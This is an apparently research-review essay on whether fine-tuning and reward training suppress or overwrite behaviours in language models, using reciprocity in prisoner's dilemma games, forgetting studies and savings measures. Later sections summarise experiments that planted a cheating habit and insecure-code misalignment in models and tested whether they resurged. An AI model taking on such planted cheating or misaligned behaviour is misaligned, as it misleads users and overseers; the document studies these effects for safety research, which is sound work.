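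Madmoun and Lahlou put the curriculum's lessons at the start of the prompts and did not change any weights, so deleting the lessons leaves exactly the original model. When they replaced the lessons with neutral ones such as "Consider your options carefully", pessimism fell below 5% of traces and earnings rose to 251.1. However, the reported cooperation rate was 0% with both kinds of lesson, so the higher earnings don't show that cooperation returned. The study is decent evidence that pessimistic information in a prompt can change how models play. Reward training could plausibly have the same effect by changing weights, since a model trained against greedy copies of itself meets defection almost every time, but this experiment did not test that.

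The sequential prisoner's dilemma makes it easier to tell a changed belief about the partner from a lost disposition to reciprocate. One player moves first, and the other sees that move before choosing. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a player's strategy in this game with three probabilities: cooperating as first mover, cooperating as second mover after cooperation, and cooperating as second mover after defection. The difference between the last two is the reciprocity gap, which here doesn't depend on predicting the partner's move. In a one-off game, an agent whose belief alone has changed will cooperate less as first mover but keep its gap as second mover, while an agent that has lost the disposition will have no gap. Lu and colleagues also ask the model what it expects the other player to do, which provides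 a separate check on the belief.

Defection is harder to interpret in a repeated game with simultaneous moves. A partner that cooperated in the last round may not cooperate in this one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent can keep defecting against a cooperative partner. The greedy agents that Piche and colleagues trained exploited cooperative partners in Trust-and-Split. A changed belief is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but ruling that out would require a test in which the agent sees its partner's move before choosing its own.

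### When training builds a new reciprocity

The opposite mistake is to see reciprocity after training and conclude that the old habit survived. In the experiment mentioned earlier, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used moral rewards to reverse a selfish strategy. One of these rewards took 3 points from Google's Gemma 2 whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and gave 0 for any other legal move. Under this reward, the model partly stopped defecting during training. In later tests it played much like models trained on the moral reward from the start, which almost never defected against a cooperator and mostly defected against a defector.

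That large reciprocity gap could have arisen in two ways. The new reward may have released a habit that Gemma already had, or it may have taught Gemma the rule from scratch, since the penalty is almost a statement of that rule. Philosophers call the second case a mimic. Their example is a tough styrofoam dish that breaks when struck, but only because someone who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart.

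Details of behaviour can help to distinguish an old habit that has returned from a new one. A returning habit should resemble the starting checkpoint's in features that the new reward did not constrain, such as how often the model forgives after mutual defection. A new habit may be tied to features of the training games. Tennant and colleagues trained models with the labels "action1" and "action2" for cooperating and defecting. The learned strategies carried over to a new pair of labels, but swapping the meanings of the original labels changed how the models played. They concluded that the models had learned fixed meanings for those labels. A habit learned from human text should depend more on what the actions do. However, small models can prefer certain labels even before training on the games, so the starting checkpoint needs to be tested with the same swap.

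### Three cases that strain the definitions

Adapter training can overwrite a disposition as well as suppress it, because the disposition in question belongs to the combined model, W + BA. Removing the adapter restores the old behaviour in either case. In the toy model, W might contribute a gain of 2. If the adapter adds −4 to b, the old route from the partner's move to the choice still works but is outweighed. If the adapter adds −2 to g, the combined model no longer has that route, even though W still contains it.

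Removing the adapter is therefore like reloading a saved checkpoint. Anyone who keeps a copy of a fully retrained model's old weights can undo its training just as easily, and nobody would take the backup as a sign that the habit survives in the new model. Adapter training may still make suppression more likely, because a low-rank change has less room to rearrange the network, but that needs testing with the adapter attached. (Scaling the adapter down gradually is a useful experiment, but it mixes the old weights back in, so it can't show what the full combination retains.)

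A second difficulty arises when a model can explain reciprocity, predict a reciprocating player's moves and play such a character on request, yet never reciprocates in its own choices. In toy terms, the model still computes x and uses it to answer questions, but g is zero for its own choices. By the definitions, the disposition is overwritten if the link from x to choice is gone, even if the model still knows about reciprocity. Abels and colleagues give a practical reason to distinguish knowing about a disposition from having it. Preferences inferred from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how models behaved in social dilemmas, while behavioural models fitted to one dilemma helped to predict choices in others.

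This case exposes a weakness in judging suppression by how much training it takes to restore a habit. A model that retains the knowledge may need only a little training to use it in its choices again, so the habit would return quickly and look suppressed. A fair test compares this model with one that has the same knowledge but never had the habit. If the second model learns to reciprocate just as fast, the knowledge explains the quick return.

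Finally, a disposition may survive under only one wording. Suppose a model defects in every version of the game except one that uses the words "cooperate" and "defect". If its reciprocity gap in that version matches the starting checkpoint's and responds to payoffs and opponents in the same way, the disposition is re-scoped, though so narrowly that it is close to suppressed. How much this matters depends on how common the wording is in use. But if the model cooperates whenever it reads "cooperate", whatever its partner does, it has no reciprocity gap in that version either. It may be following an association between words, so its cooperation is little evidence that reciprocity survived.

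### Is every lost habit merely suppressed?

Prompting or retraining can make a capable model play tit-for-tat, whether or not it had that habit before. If this were enough to call a habit suppressed, the term would cover every lost habit and every habit the model never had. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) uses a similarly broad criterion for capabilities. It counts a pretrained capability as relevant to a new task if fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used can turn it into correct answers, and it treats large pretrained models as likely to have at least one relevant capability. This criterion is reasonable for studying how fine-tuning reuses old abilities, but if it were used to test for suppression, almost any habit would pass.

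Accounts of fragility have the same problem. If "fragile" means "would break if struck under standard conditions", and any conditions that let an object break count as standard, then everything that can break is fragile.

The reply is to make the notion comparative, by measuring how much training it takes to bring the habit back and how much it takes to get the same result in a control that doesn't have the old machinery. If the trained model regains its reciprocity gap in 20 updates and the control needs 400, the old training has left something behind, an advantage researchers call savings. If the figures are 380 and 400, the habit is as good as overwritten. This reply seems to me right in substance, but it means that without a control we learn very little from a report that reciprocity "came back" after retraining.

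The ideal control, taken from research on removing knowledge from models, is a model that never trained on any example of the behaviour. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, count a behaviour as unlearned when the model is statistically indistinguishable from this control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same standard to further training. Training on harmless data should not bring forgotten content back in a model retrained without that content, so its return in the unlearned model is a sign of incomplete removal. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had "forgotten" a type of handwritten digit relearned it less readily than a model retrained without it, while generators that had forgotten a facial attribute relearned it more readily.

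No such control exists for reciprocity. Human writing is full of favours and grudges, and removing every example from the training data would produce a very different model. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities from their definition for a similar reason. One substitute is to add a habit by fine-tuning, train it away, and use the checkpoint from before it was added as the control, though such a habit may be shallower than one from pretraining. Another is to teach the same model an arbitrary rule of similar complexity, such as cooperating only after the other player defects. If the model learns reciprocity much more easily than this reverse rule, the old habit could be the cause, but so could general knowledge of human behaviour.

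The kind of pressure matters as well as the amount. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests whether a removed behaviour returns after fine-tuning on the data that first induced it, and also after fine-tuning on reasoning data. A return in the second test is stronger evidence that the mechanism behind the behaviour survived, because reasoning data doesn't teach the behaviour. The study also checks that general ability has survived. That check is essential here too, because a model that can no longer follow the payoffs will fail to reciprocate even if its disposition to do so is intact.

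Prompts allow a similar comparison without changing any weights. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, optimises prompt tokens to draw out a behaviour and defines the behaviour's "conditional distance" as the fewest tokens that reach a set level of performance. In a model with 70 million parameters, four tokens were enough for nearly perfect repetition of a single token, while repeating a nine-token string took 64. A tester could compare how many tokens it takes to draw reciprocity out of the trained model with how many it takes to draw out the reversed rule. A long optimised prompt can contain the rule itself, so only a short one is good evidence that the rule came from the model.

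### What each outcome predicts

The table applies these definitions to reciprocity and the five kinds of test. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Interventions include steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, and clamping, which holds the activation along one direction at a set value. "Returns" means that the reciprocity gap reappears, and "control" means a model with similar knowledge but without the old habit. Probes are the worst of these tests at distinguishing the outcomes, because any model that follows the game probably represents its partner's last move, whether or not that move affects its choice.

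| Test | Suppressed | Re-scoped | Overwritten | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | Returns with much less training than the control needs, perhaps even on unrelated data | Spreads quickly from the contexts where it survived | Takes about as much training as in the control | Returns quickly after training with cooperative partners |
| Wording or persona | Absent under ordinary wordings, though a few unusual prompts may release it | Present under some ordinary wordings or personas and absent under others | Appears only when the prompt supplies the rule | Returns when the prompt gives good reason to expect cooperation |
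| Unfamiliar opponents | Stays absent, even with a partner that visibly cooperates first | Returns with some kinds of opponent | Stays absent with all opponents | Returns when the partner visibly cooperates first |
| Linear probes | Signals that fed the old choice stay readable | The same signals stay readable, along with the context that switches the habit on or off | Signals specific to the habit fade, though the partner's last move may stay readable | Signals for the old choice stay readable, and expected cooperation reads low |
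| Interventions | Weakening the push towards defection reopens the gap | Changing the represented context reopens the gap | Cooperation may rise, but equally after cooperation and defection | Raising the expected chance of cooperation restores cooperative play |

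## Why behaviour can change long before the representation behind it

Small changes to a model's weights can stop a behaviour, while the internal representation that supports it may last much longer. Luo and colleagues measured both losses in the same network and traced them to different causes. A steady push from the training data changes the network's output, while random variation between updates slowly erodes the representation. Early in training, then, a lost behaviour is more likely to be suppressed than overwritten. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so whether the same holds for training with rewards remains open.

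### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what the models could forget. Each sentence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, other rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 symbols. In the main experiment, any of six pairs can replace a given symbol, much as one idea can be worded in six ways. No pair can replace more than one symbol, so the rules that produced a sentence can be worked out from the finished sentence.

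After a million training steps on this language, they fine-tuned the network on sentences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The other three pairs no longer appeared in the training data, but the training included no special penalty for them.

In the sentences the network generated, the share of choices that used a deleted rule fell quickly from one half to near zero and stayed there. To check the representation, Luo and colleagues replaced one pair in a sentence with a deleted pair of the same meaning and compared the network's later activations in the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the network still represents the two pairs as equivalent. After the network stopped generating deleted pairs, the similarity stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it began to fall. Until then, the network could also predict the next symbol almost as well as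 possible from a context written with deleted pairs.

The behaviour disappeared in stages, starting with the rules that produce neighbouring symbols and ending with the rule that organises the whole sentence. The time a level took to disappear grew roughly in proportion to k^(level/2), where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol, so with three kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. But the representations at the levels checked all began to fade at about the same time.

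### Steady pushes and random drift

Behaviour can change quickly because the network already has the features it needs. Suppose the network writes each of six pairs with probability 1/6, and the new data contain only three of them, each with probability 1/3. In a simplified model with fixed features, the first update is proportional to the new probability minus the old one, which is +1/6 for each remaining pair and −1/6 for each removed pair. The network can start to favour the remaining pairs without relearning what any pair means.

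This explains the timing only for the lowest-level rules. When Luo and colleagues trained a linear approximation of the network, whose features cannot change, the higher-level rules took longer to disappear than they did in the real network. So the features adapt somewhat during the fast phase. The regular pattern at the higher levels is still unexplained.

The slow loss has a different cause. Each update uses a random batch of sentences, so it combines a consistent push with random variation. Once the behaviour fits the new data, most of the push is gone but the variation continues. The optimiser in these experiments, Adam, rescales updates so that each one moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η, however large or small the gradient is. After t steps, a weight has therefore moved by about:

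steady push: η × t

random variation: η × √t

At a learning rate of 0.0001, 10,000 steps move a weight by about 1 if they all go in the same direction, but by only about 0.01 if their directions are random. At learning rate η, moving a weight a distance d therefore takes about d/η consistent steps or (d/η)² random ones. The time to suppress a behaviour through consistent steps should therefore scale as the inverse of the learning rate, and the time to lose the representation through random steps as the inverse square.

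Cutting the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003 makes suppression about 3.3 times slower and loss of the representation about 11 times slower. If suppression originally took 1,000 steps and loss of the representation took 100,000, they would now take about 3,300 and 1.1 million. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which the behaviour is gone but the representation is intact.

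Luo and colleagues tested this at three learning rates, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The behaviour curves lined up when they multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, and the representation curves lined up when they used the learning rate squared instead. In a second test, they stopped penalising any symbol that was already about 3,000 times less likely than the network's top choice. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representation decayed on the same schedule. This is good evidence that the slow loss of the representation doesn't come from continuing to push the old behaviour down.

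Two common additions to training change how soon the representation is lost but barely affect how soon the network stops using the deleted rules. The first pulls every weight back towards its pretrained value at each step. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representation, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run, although the network still stopped using the deleted rules. The second, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero and so away from its pretrained value. It acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time random drift would have taken, the representation was lost substantially earlier.

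### Relearning before and after the slow loss

If the old representation is still there, retraining should be able to reuse it. Luo and colleagues took the network at different points in the fine-tuning, retrained it on the full language, and counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of its choices. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights.

| Retraining starts | Lowest-level rules | Two middle levels | Top-level rule |
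|---|---|---|---|
| After the behaviour is gone, before the representation fades | Slower than from random weights | Faster | Faster, by the largest factor |
| After the representation is gone | Slower | Slower | Still faster |

The results for the upper levels fit savings, but the experiment used a single random seed. It also shows two ways to misread relearning. First, relearning began to slow while a linear probe could still read the old representation almost perfectly, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely and so left retraining more to undo. Second, the lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch even while their representation was intact, because a fresh network learns them in very few steps. A simple habit could therefore return slowly, or show no savings, without having been overwritten.

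The gap between losing the behaviour and losing the representation was smaller in ordinary language. In the English–French experiment mentioned earlier, a 34-million-parameter model largely stopped writing French well before step 100 of its English-only training. To track the representation, Luo and colleagues compared the model's activations for French sentences with its activations for the same sentences with the words shuffled. After about step 100, the two sets of activations became much more alike, which suggests the model was losing the ability to tell French sentences from shuffled French words.

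The model relearned French quickly when retraining started from step 100. From step 1,000 onwards, it relearned French nearly as slowly as a model that had only ever seen English, which suggests the language was mostly lost by then. The pattern was similar for English and Turkish, which share less structure. In two larger models for writing code, where fine-tuning removed certain formatting styles, the gap between losing the behaviour and losing the ability to relearn it quickly appeared only in some cases. The order of these two losses is better supported than any particular ratio between their timings.

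An intact representation is also only part of a disposition. In the toy model of reciprocity, the partner's last move, x, must still affect the choice, and Luo's main measures resemble a test of only whether x is represented. They show that the network could still interpret deleted rules in its input, but not that it retained everything it had used to produce them. When the first half of a sentence contained deleted rules, the network usually interpreted it correctly and then continued with kept rules. A model trained to defect might similarly interpret a cooperative exchange correctly and still defect.

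### How far reward training moves a model

There is indirect evidence that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially as the model improved on the new task. Reinforcement learning also changed internal representations less. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity to the original model's was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means the representations are arranged in the same way.

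Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning that it trains on the model's own current outputs. Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and both B and C are correct. Rewarding correct answers removes A and tends to preserve the ratio between the other two, which gives 60% B and 40% C. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use C ends at 100% C. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved further from where it began. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

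KL(new, old) = sum over answers of P_new × ln(P_new / P_old)

The distance from the original model is 0.69 for the rewarded model and 1.61 for the supervised one. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the solution closest to the original model among those that always earn the reward. They call this preference "RL's razor". Real neural networks don't strictly meet the assumptions.

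They also found that distance from the original model on the new task, calculated using the same measure with the two models swapped, predicted forgetting on other tasks. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on examples chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Low forgetting therefore depends on how close the trained model stays to the original, and reinforcement learning is only one way to keep it close.

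In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found similarly large differences in Llama and Qwen models. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points of accuracy. A negative loss means accuracy on the other tasks improved slightly.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
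| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which could have explained the result. Removing the penalty made little difference in most comparisons. But distance from the original model predicted forgetting less well than in Shenfeld's experiments, with a correlation of 0.52.

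Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy training explains the reduced forgetting. Using a lower learning rate and smaller batches, they repeated the comparison on general knowledge, where the supervised Llama model had forgotten the most. Supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. On-policy training kept some advantage in other experiments. For a Qwen model trained on bar exam questions, ordinary supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while an on-policy variant gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Much of the contrast in the table above seems to come from the choice of settings, though probably not all of it.

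Reinforcement learning again appears to preserve more of the model's internals than supervised fine-tuning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified the circuit of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used to answer science questions. After two passes through the training data, 72.5% of those heads were still in the circuit under reinforcement learning, compared with 59.0% under supervised fine-tuning. Yet the reinforcement-learning model's outputs differed more from the original model's. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning replaces many internal features while reinforcement learning largely keeps them. Similar outputs therefore do not reliably indicate similar internal mechanisms, at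 least in that Qwen model.

The study closest to social dispositions is *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on maths and code, then measured 15 traits, including sycophancy and a stated preference for coordinating with other AI systems. Scores moved by an average of 1.53 percentage points after reinforcement learning and 4.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Of 60 combinations of model and trait, 3 clearly shifted under reinforcement learning and 18 under supervised fine-tuning.

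This comparison favours reinforcement learning for reasons that have little to do with rewards. The supervised runs on maths used a peak learning rate four times as high and more than twice as many steps. The reinforcement-learning runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps and included a small penalty for moving away from the original model. More importantly, a maths reward, unlike a payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, gives a model no incentive to become less cooperative.

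### Why staying close doesn't protect cooperation

RL's razor picks the solution closest to the starting model among those that earn the full reward. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, only constant defection earns the full reward, so the closest solution includes no cooperation. The more often the model cooperates at the start, the farther it is from that solution. The KL divergence to constant defection is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, for a model that cooperates 80% of the time, and 4.61 for one that cooperates 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues found in a simple simulation that reward-style training also begins to cause forgetting when its target is far from the starting point. A strongly cooperative model may be such a case, although the simulation used bell curves, not language models.

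The average shift can be small even when a single trait is lost. If one of Elcock's 60 combinations had moved by 60 points and the rest had not moved, the average shift would have been 1 point, less than the reported 1.53. A model could keep its knowledge, politeness and maths skill while losing reciprocity completely. None of these comparisons of the two training methods measured reciprocity in games.

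Most figures on forgetting also measure behaviour, so they can't show whether an ability was suppressed or overwritten. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the lost accuracy was in tasks where the model had to write out an answer, such as coding and maths, while multiple-choice scores fell less. Some of what researchers count as forgetting may be knowledge that the model still has but no longer expresses well.

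Reinforcement learning can lose old behaviours too. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which developers removed the penalty for moving away from the original model while training an agent pretrained on video. The agent made some initial progress, then its training collapsed, which the developers blamed on forgetting. In robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when training combined a large pretrained model, on-policy reinforcement learning and low-rank adapters, but severe forgetting when any one of these was removed. Piche and colleagues used all three when they trained language models to play games, which is mild evidence that the old representations survived.

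In multi-agent training, random drift could plausibly overwrite the old representation or leave it largely in place. Rewards usually provide a noisier signal than worked examples. If only a tenth of each update pushes consistently towards defection, suppression takes ten times as long, while random drift continues at about the same pace. When the behaviour disappeared, the old representation would therefore have less time left before drift erased it. But once a model has settled into constant defection in a simple game, drift may almost stop, because identical rewards give GRPO no training signal. This assumes that weight decay or another part of the training doesn't keep moving the weights.

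Negotiation games are less likely to settle in this way, because the agents produce varied messages and a partner that is also learning keeps changing which messages earn reward. Even against the frozen GPT-OSS, Piche's agent kept increasing its lead. Long runs of this kind could combine continued pressure from the reward with a lot of random drift, and the number of steps alone won't show how much of the old representation is left. The distance the weights have moved won't show it either, since Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in that distance between runs that forgot severely and runs that didn't.

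Researchers could check for Luo's pattern directly by repeating a multi-agent run at a third of the original learning rate and saving checkpoints throughout. If the same two processes cause the changes, reciprocity should take about three times as long to disappear from play, and its representation should take about nine times as long to fade.

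## Whether further fine-tuning brings the old disposition back

If the mechanism behind a lost behaviour is still in the model, a little more training may bring the behaviour back. One test is to train the model on examples of the old behaviour, such as games in which an agent returns its partner's cooperation, and count how many examples it needs before it reciprocates as the starting checkpoint did. Another is to train it on something unrelated to the games, such as arithmetic or code, and check whether it starts to reciprocate again.

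If the old disposition returns after fine-tuning on unrelated data, that is stronger evidence of suppression, because the model can't have learned the disposition from that data. In the toy model, b is a push against cooperation, and g makes the choice depend on the partner's last move. Unrelated training could easily wear b away by accident, but it is much less likely to create g from nothing.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a test in which researchers erase a concept from a model, then fine-tune it on paragraphs about the concept that don't answer the test questions. They count any recovery as a sign of suppression. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports recovery from even less related data, with some models that seemed to have lost their mathematical ability regaining it after training on formatting alone.

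If further fine-tuning does not bring the old disposition back, that is much weaker evidence than if it does. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer completed a memorised secret. Fifty steps of training on background text left the secret's probability below 0.3%, but one to three steps on the secret itself raised it above 90%. The paper concludes that the edit never removed the secret. The small number of steps supports this only if a model that had never seen the secret would need more steps to learn it, and a few steps may be enough to teach a model a single string.

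### Savings and resurgence

Both terms come from the psychology of learning. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments comparing the time needed to learn a list of nonsense syllables with the time needed to relearn it later. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* explains that he measured the share of the original time that relearning saved. Relearning in half the time gives savings of 0.5, and taking as long as before gives 0. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with one person over 70 hours in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* and got similar results.

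The idea of resurgence comes from experiments with rewards. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, had students play a computer game in which clicking a key destroyed enemy planes. Later, that key stopped working and a second one worked instead. When the second key also stopped working, students went back to clicking the first, although it still did nothing.

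For language models, the word is used more loosely to mean the return of a trained-out behaviour after any further training. Copying the students' experiment exactly would achieve little with GRPO. If greedy play stopped earning reward and no other behaviour earned any either, all the rewards would be identical and the model would not change.

Savings carry over more directly:

savings = 1 − (examples the trained model needs / examples a control needs)

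Suppose a game-trained model regains the starting checkpoint's reciprocity gap after 200 examples, and a control without the old habit reaches the same gap after 1,000. Savings are 1 − 200/1,000, or 0.8. If the game-trained model needs as many examples as the control, savings are zero, and if it needs 1,500, they are −0.5. Savings can be negative even when a representation is intact, as with the lowest-level rules in the grammar that Luo and colleagues studied.

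Savings can be negative because the trained model has training to undo and the control doesn't. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) dealt with this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* by matching the starting scores. They fine-tuned base models towards a behaviour, then away from it until the score was close to its original level, and then towards it again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned in the third, although they all began that stage with about the same score. This held for safe answers, broadly misaligned answers and the sentiment of film reviews. This is good evidence that earlier training can leave a trace that isn't visible in behaviour, but all three stages used supervised training rather than multi-agent rewards.

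### What to compare the model with

Ebbinghaus could compare relearning with first learning, but every ordinary language model has already been exposed to reciprocity in pretraining. Testers therefore have to construct a control, and their choice of control can determine the result.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Marosi and Antal trained small models on chess games and withheld one skill from some of them, replying when the king is in check. These models read games that contained such replies but were never trained to predict them. Marosi and Antal then switched the missing training on and counted the data each model needed. They also taught other models the skill, removed it, and taught it again. The table converts their results into savings.

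| Model | Control | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the skill | Untrained network | above 0.99 |
| Never trained on the skill | The same model learning a scrambled rule | 0.58 to 0.94 |
| Learned the skill, then lost it | Model never trained on the skill | 0.80 to 0.95 |

An untrained network is a very poor control for a pretrained model. A good control would give savings near zero in the first two rows, because those models had no trained skill to recover. Counting a short warm-up before the retraining lowers the first figure to between 0.92 and 0.97, which is still far too high. These models learned the skill quickly because they had already learned most of what it requires from the rest of the games.

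The scrambled rule corresponds to an unfamiliar convention. It swapped the labels of the moves in a fixed way, so the right reply to check became arbitrary. Marosi and Antal confirmed that the two rules were equally hard to learn by teaching both to untrained networks, which needed the same amount of data to within 6%. A tester could similarly use the convention "cooperate if your partner just picked the option listed first", which, like reciprocity, depends on one yes-or-no fact about the partner's last move. Training small untrained networks on both could show whether they are equally hard to learn.

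Another candidate is the reversed rule mentioned earlier, cooperating only after the partner defects, which uses the same information as reciprocity. In the toy model, a suppressed habit still has a g of 2, so restoring reciprocity only requires changing b, while learning the reversed rule requires moving g from 2 to −2. If training has overwritten the habit and g is 0, learning either rule requires moving g by 2. Learning reciprocity much faster than the reversed rule would therefore suggest that g survived.

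However, the second row of the table shows how large a difference general knowledge alone can produce, and using the unfamiliar convention as a control doesn't rule out this effect either. Savings measured against either control are therefore an upper estimate of the old habit's contribution.

The comparison in the third row avoids this problem, but it requires models pretrained without the disposition. Developers could train small ones on filtered text, though the filter would miss much of the text that teaches the disposition. When Marosi and Antal removed every game that contained a check, the models still ranked the reply that was actually played above all other legal replies in 65–68% of test games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. Text about prices, promises and revenge could similarly teach reciprocity indirectly.

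Even this control can give an unclear answer. For subject–verb agreement in ordinary web text, models never trained on the skill needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much data to learn it as models that had lost it needed to relearn it, so savings ranged from −0.25 to 0.63. In those experiments, removal had not reduced the skill to the level of the untrained models. Reciprocity is probably more like grammar than like replying to check, because it leaves traces throughout human text. A small control also can't substitute for a large model, since models needed less data to learn a withheld skill as they got better at everything else.

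Marosi and Antal got a much clearer result from unrelated data, using a proper control. They took models that had unlearned how to reply legally to check through gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the correct answers, and resumed training on everything except replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models scored 0.81–0.91 on a measure of legal replies, where 1 is perfect. The scores of control models, which had never been trained on the skill, changed by less than 0.03. This result would be expected if the skill had been suppressed, though gradient ascent is a cruder way to remove a behaviour than rewards in a game.

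### A planted cheating habit

When researchers train a habit into a model themselves, they can use the original model as a control. He, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, then trained the habit away. To instill the habit, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 worked multiple-choice questions. Four fifths contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had chosen it, and the worked solutions followed the cue.

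They then tried to suppress the cheating with 1,000 new questions that also contained cues. The supervised version used examples of honest reasoning that ended in the right answer. The GRPO version gave a reward of +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one. They measured cheating by how often adding a cue made a model switch to the planted answer on questions it had answered correctly without one. This rate was 26.1% in the untouched model and 70.3% in the model with the cheating habit. The table shows the results of the suppression training, averaged over three runs.

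| Suppression method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training nearly doubled the rate of cheating after both standard methods, but it restored less than a tenth of the cheating that suppression had removed. The models got a little over half of the 200 test questions right without a cue, so the rise amounts to roughly five or six more questions in each run. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, unrelated training after supervised suppression barely raised the rate (from 3.9% to 4.5%).

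The rise is harder to interpret because GPT-OSS already followed misleading hints at a rate of 26.1% before it was trained to cheat, and suppression took it well below that level. A rise to 11% or 12% could be the planted habit returning, or the model drifting back towards its original tendency to follow hints. One way to tell would be to give the untouched model the same suppression and then the same reasoning examples. If its rate rose just as much, the planted habit would not be needed to explain the rise.

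Direct retraining gave no sign of savings, meaning faster relearning of the old habit. The first 2,000 examples had raised the rate to 70.3%, but another 2,000 raised it only to about 36% in the suppressed models. This comparison is rough because the two rounds may not have used the same training settings. It also doesn't show that suppression overwrote the habit, since the retraining had to undo the training in honest answering as well as bring back the cheating.

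PEARL, He and Jiang's method, is a version of GRPO in which some attempts start partway through a saved cheating response. Once ordinary GRPO has made cheating rare, it has little effect on what the model would do after starting to cheat. Training on games may leave a similar gap. Two agents that always defect never reach a fifth round of mutual cooperation, so their updates don't directly train what they would do there.

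A second planted behaviour did not come back after unrelated training. He, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS on insecure code until 29.5% of its responses to open-ended prompts were misaligned, then cut the rate to 3.8% with supervised training on safe answers. Further training on the reasoning examples kept the rate low or reduced it. Training on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%, compared with 6.3% for models suppressed with GRPO after a supervised warm-up. The same data raised the rate in the original model from about 1% to about 30%, so the suppressed models picked up the behaviour less readily than the original did.

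These experiments are probably better evidence about recently planted habits than about inherited ones. A habit learned from 2,000 examples may depend on a small change to the weights that later training can cancel. Reciprocity is learned from a vast amount of text and is probably connected to much else that the model has learned, which could make it more likely to return.

### Which data count as unrelated

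Fine-tuning can bring out a behaviour that is absent from the fine-tuning data. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters. One character explained science in the style of a rubber duck and also discouraged human friendships. Training on the documents alone did not change the models' behaviour. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the models to show one of a character's two traits, the other trait appeared in 23–93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. When they instead fine-tuned on similar traits that the documents didn't describe, that other trait appeared in 0–10% of answers.

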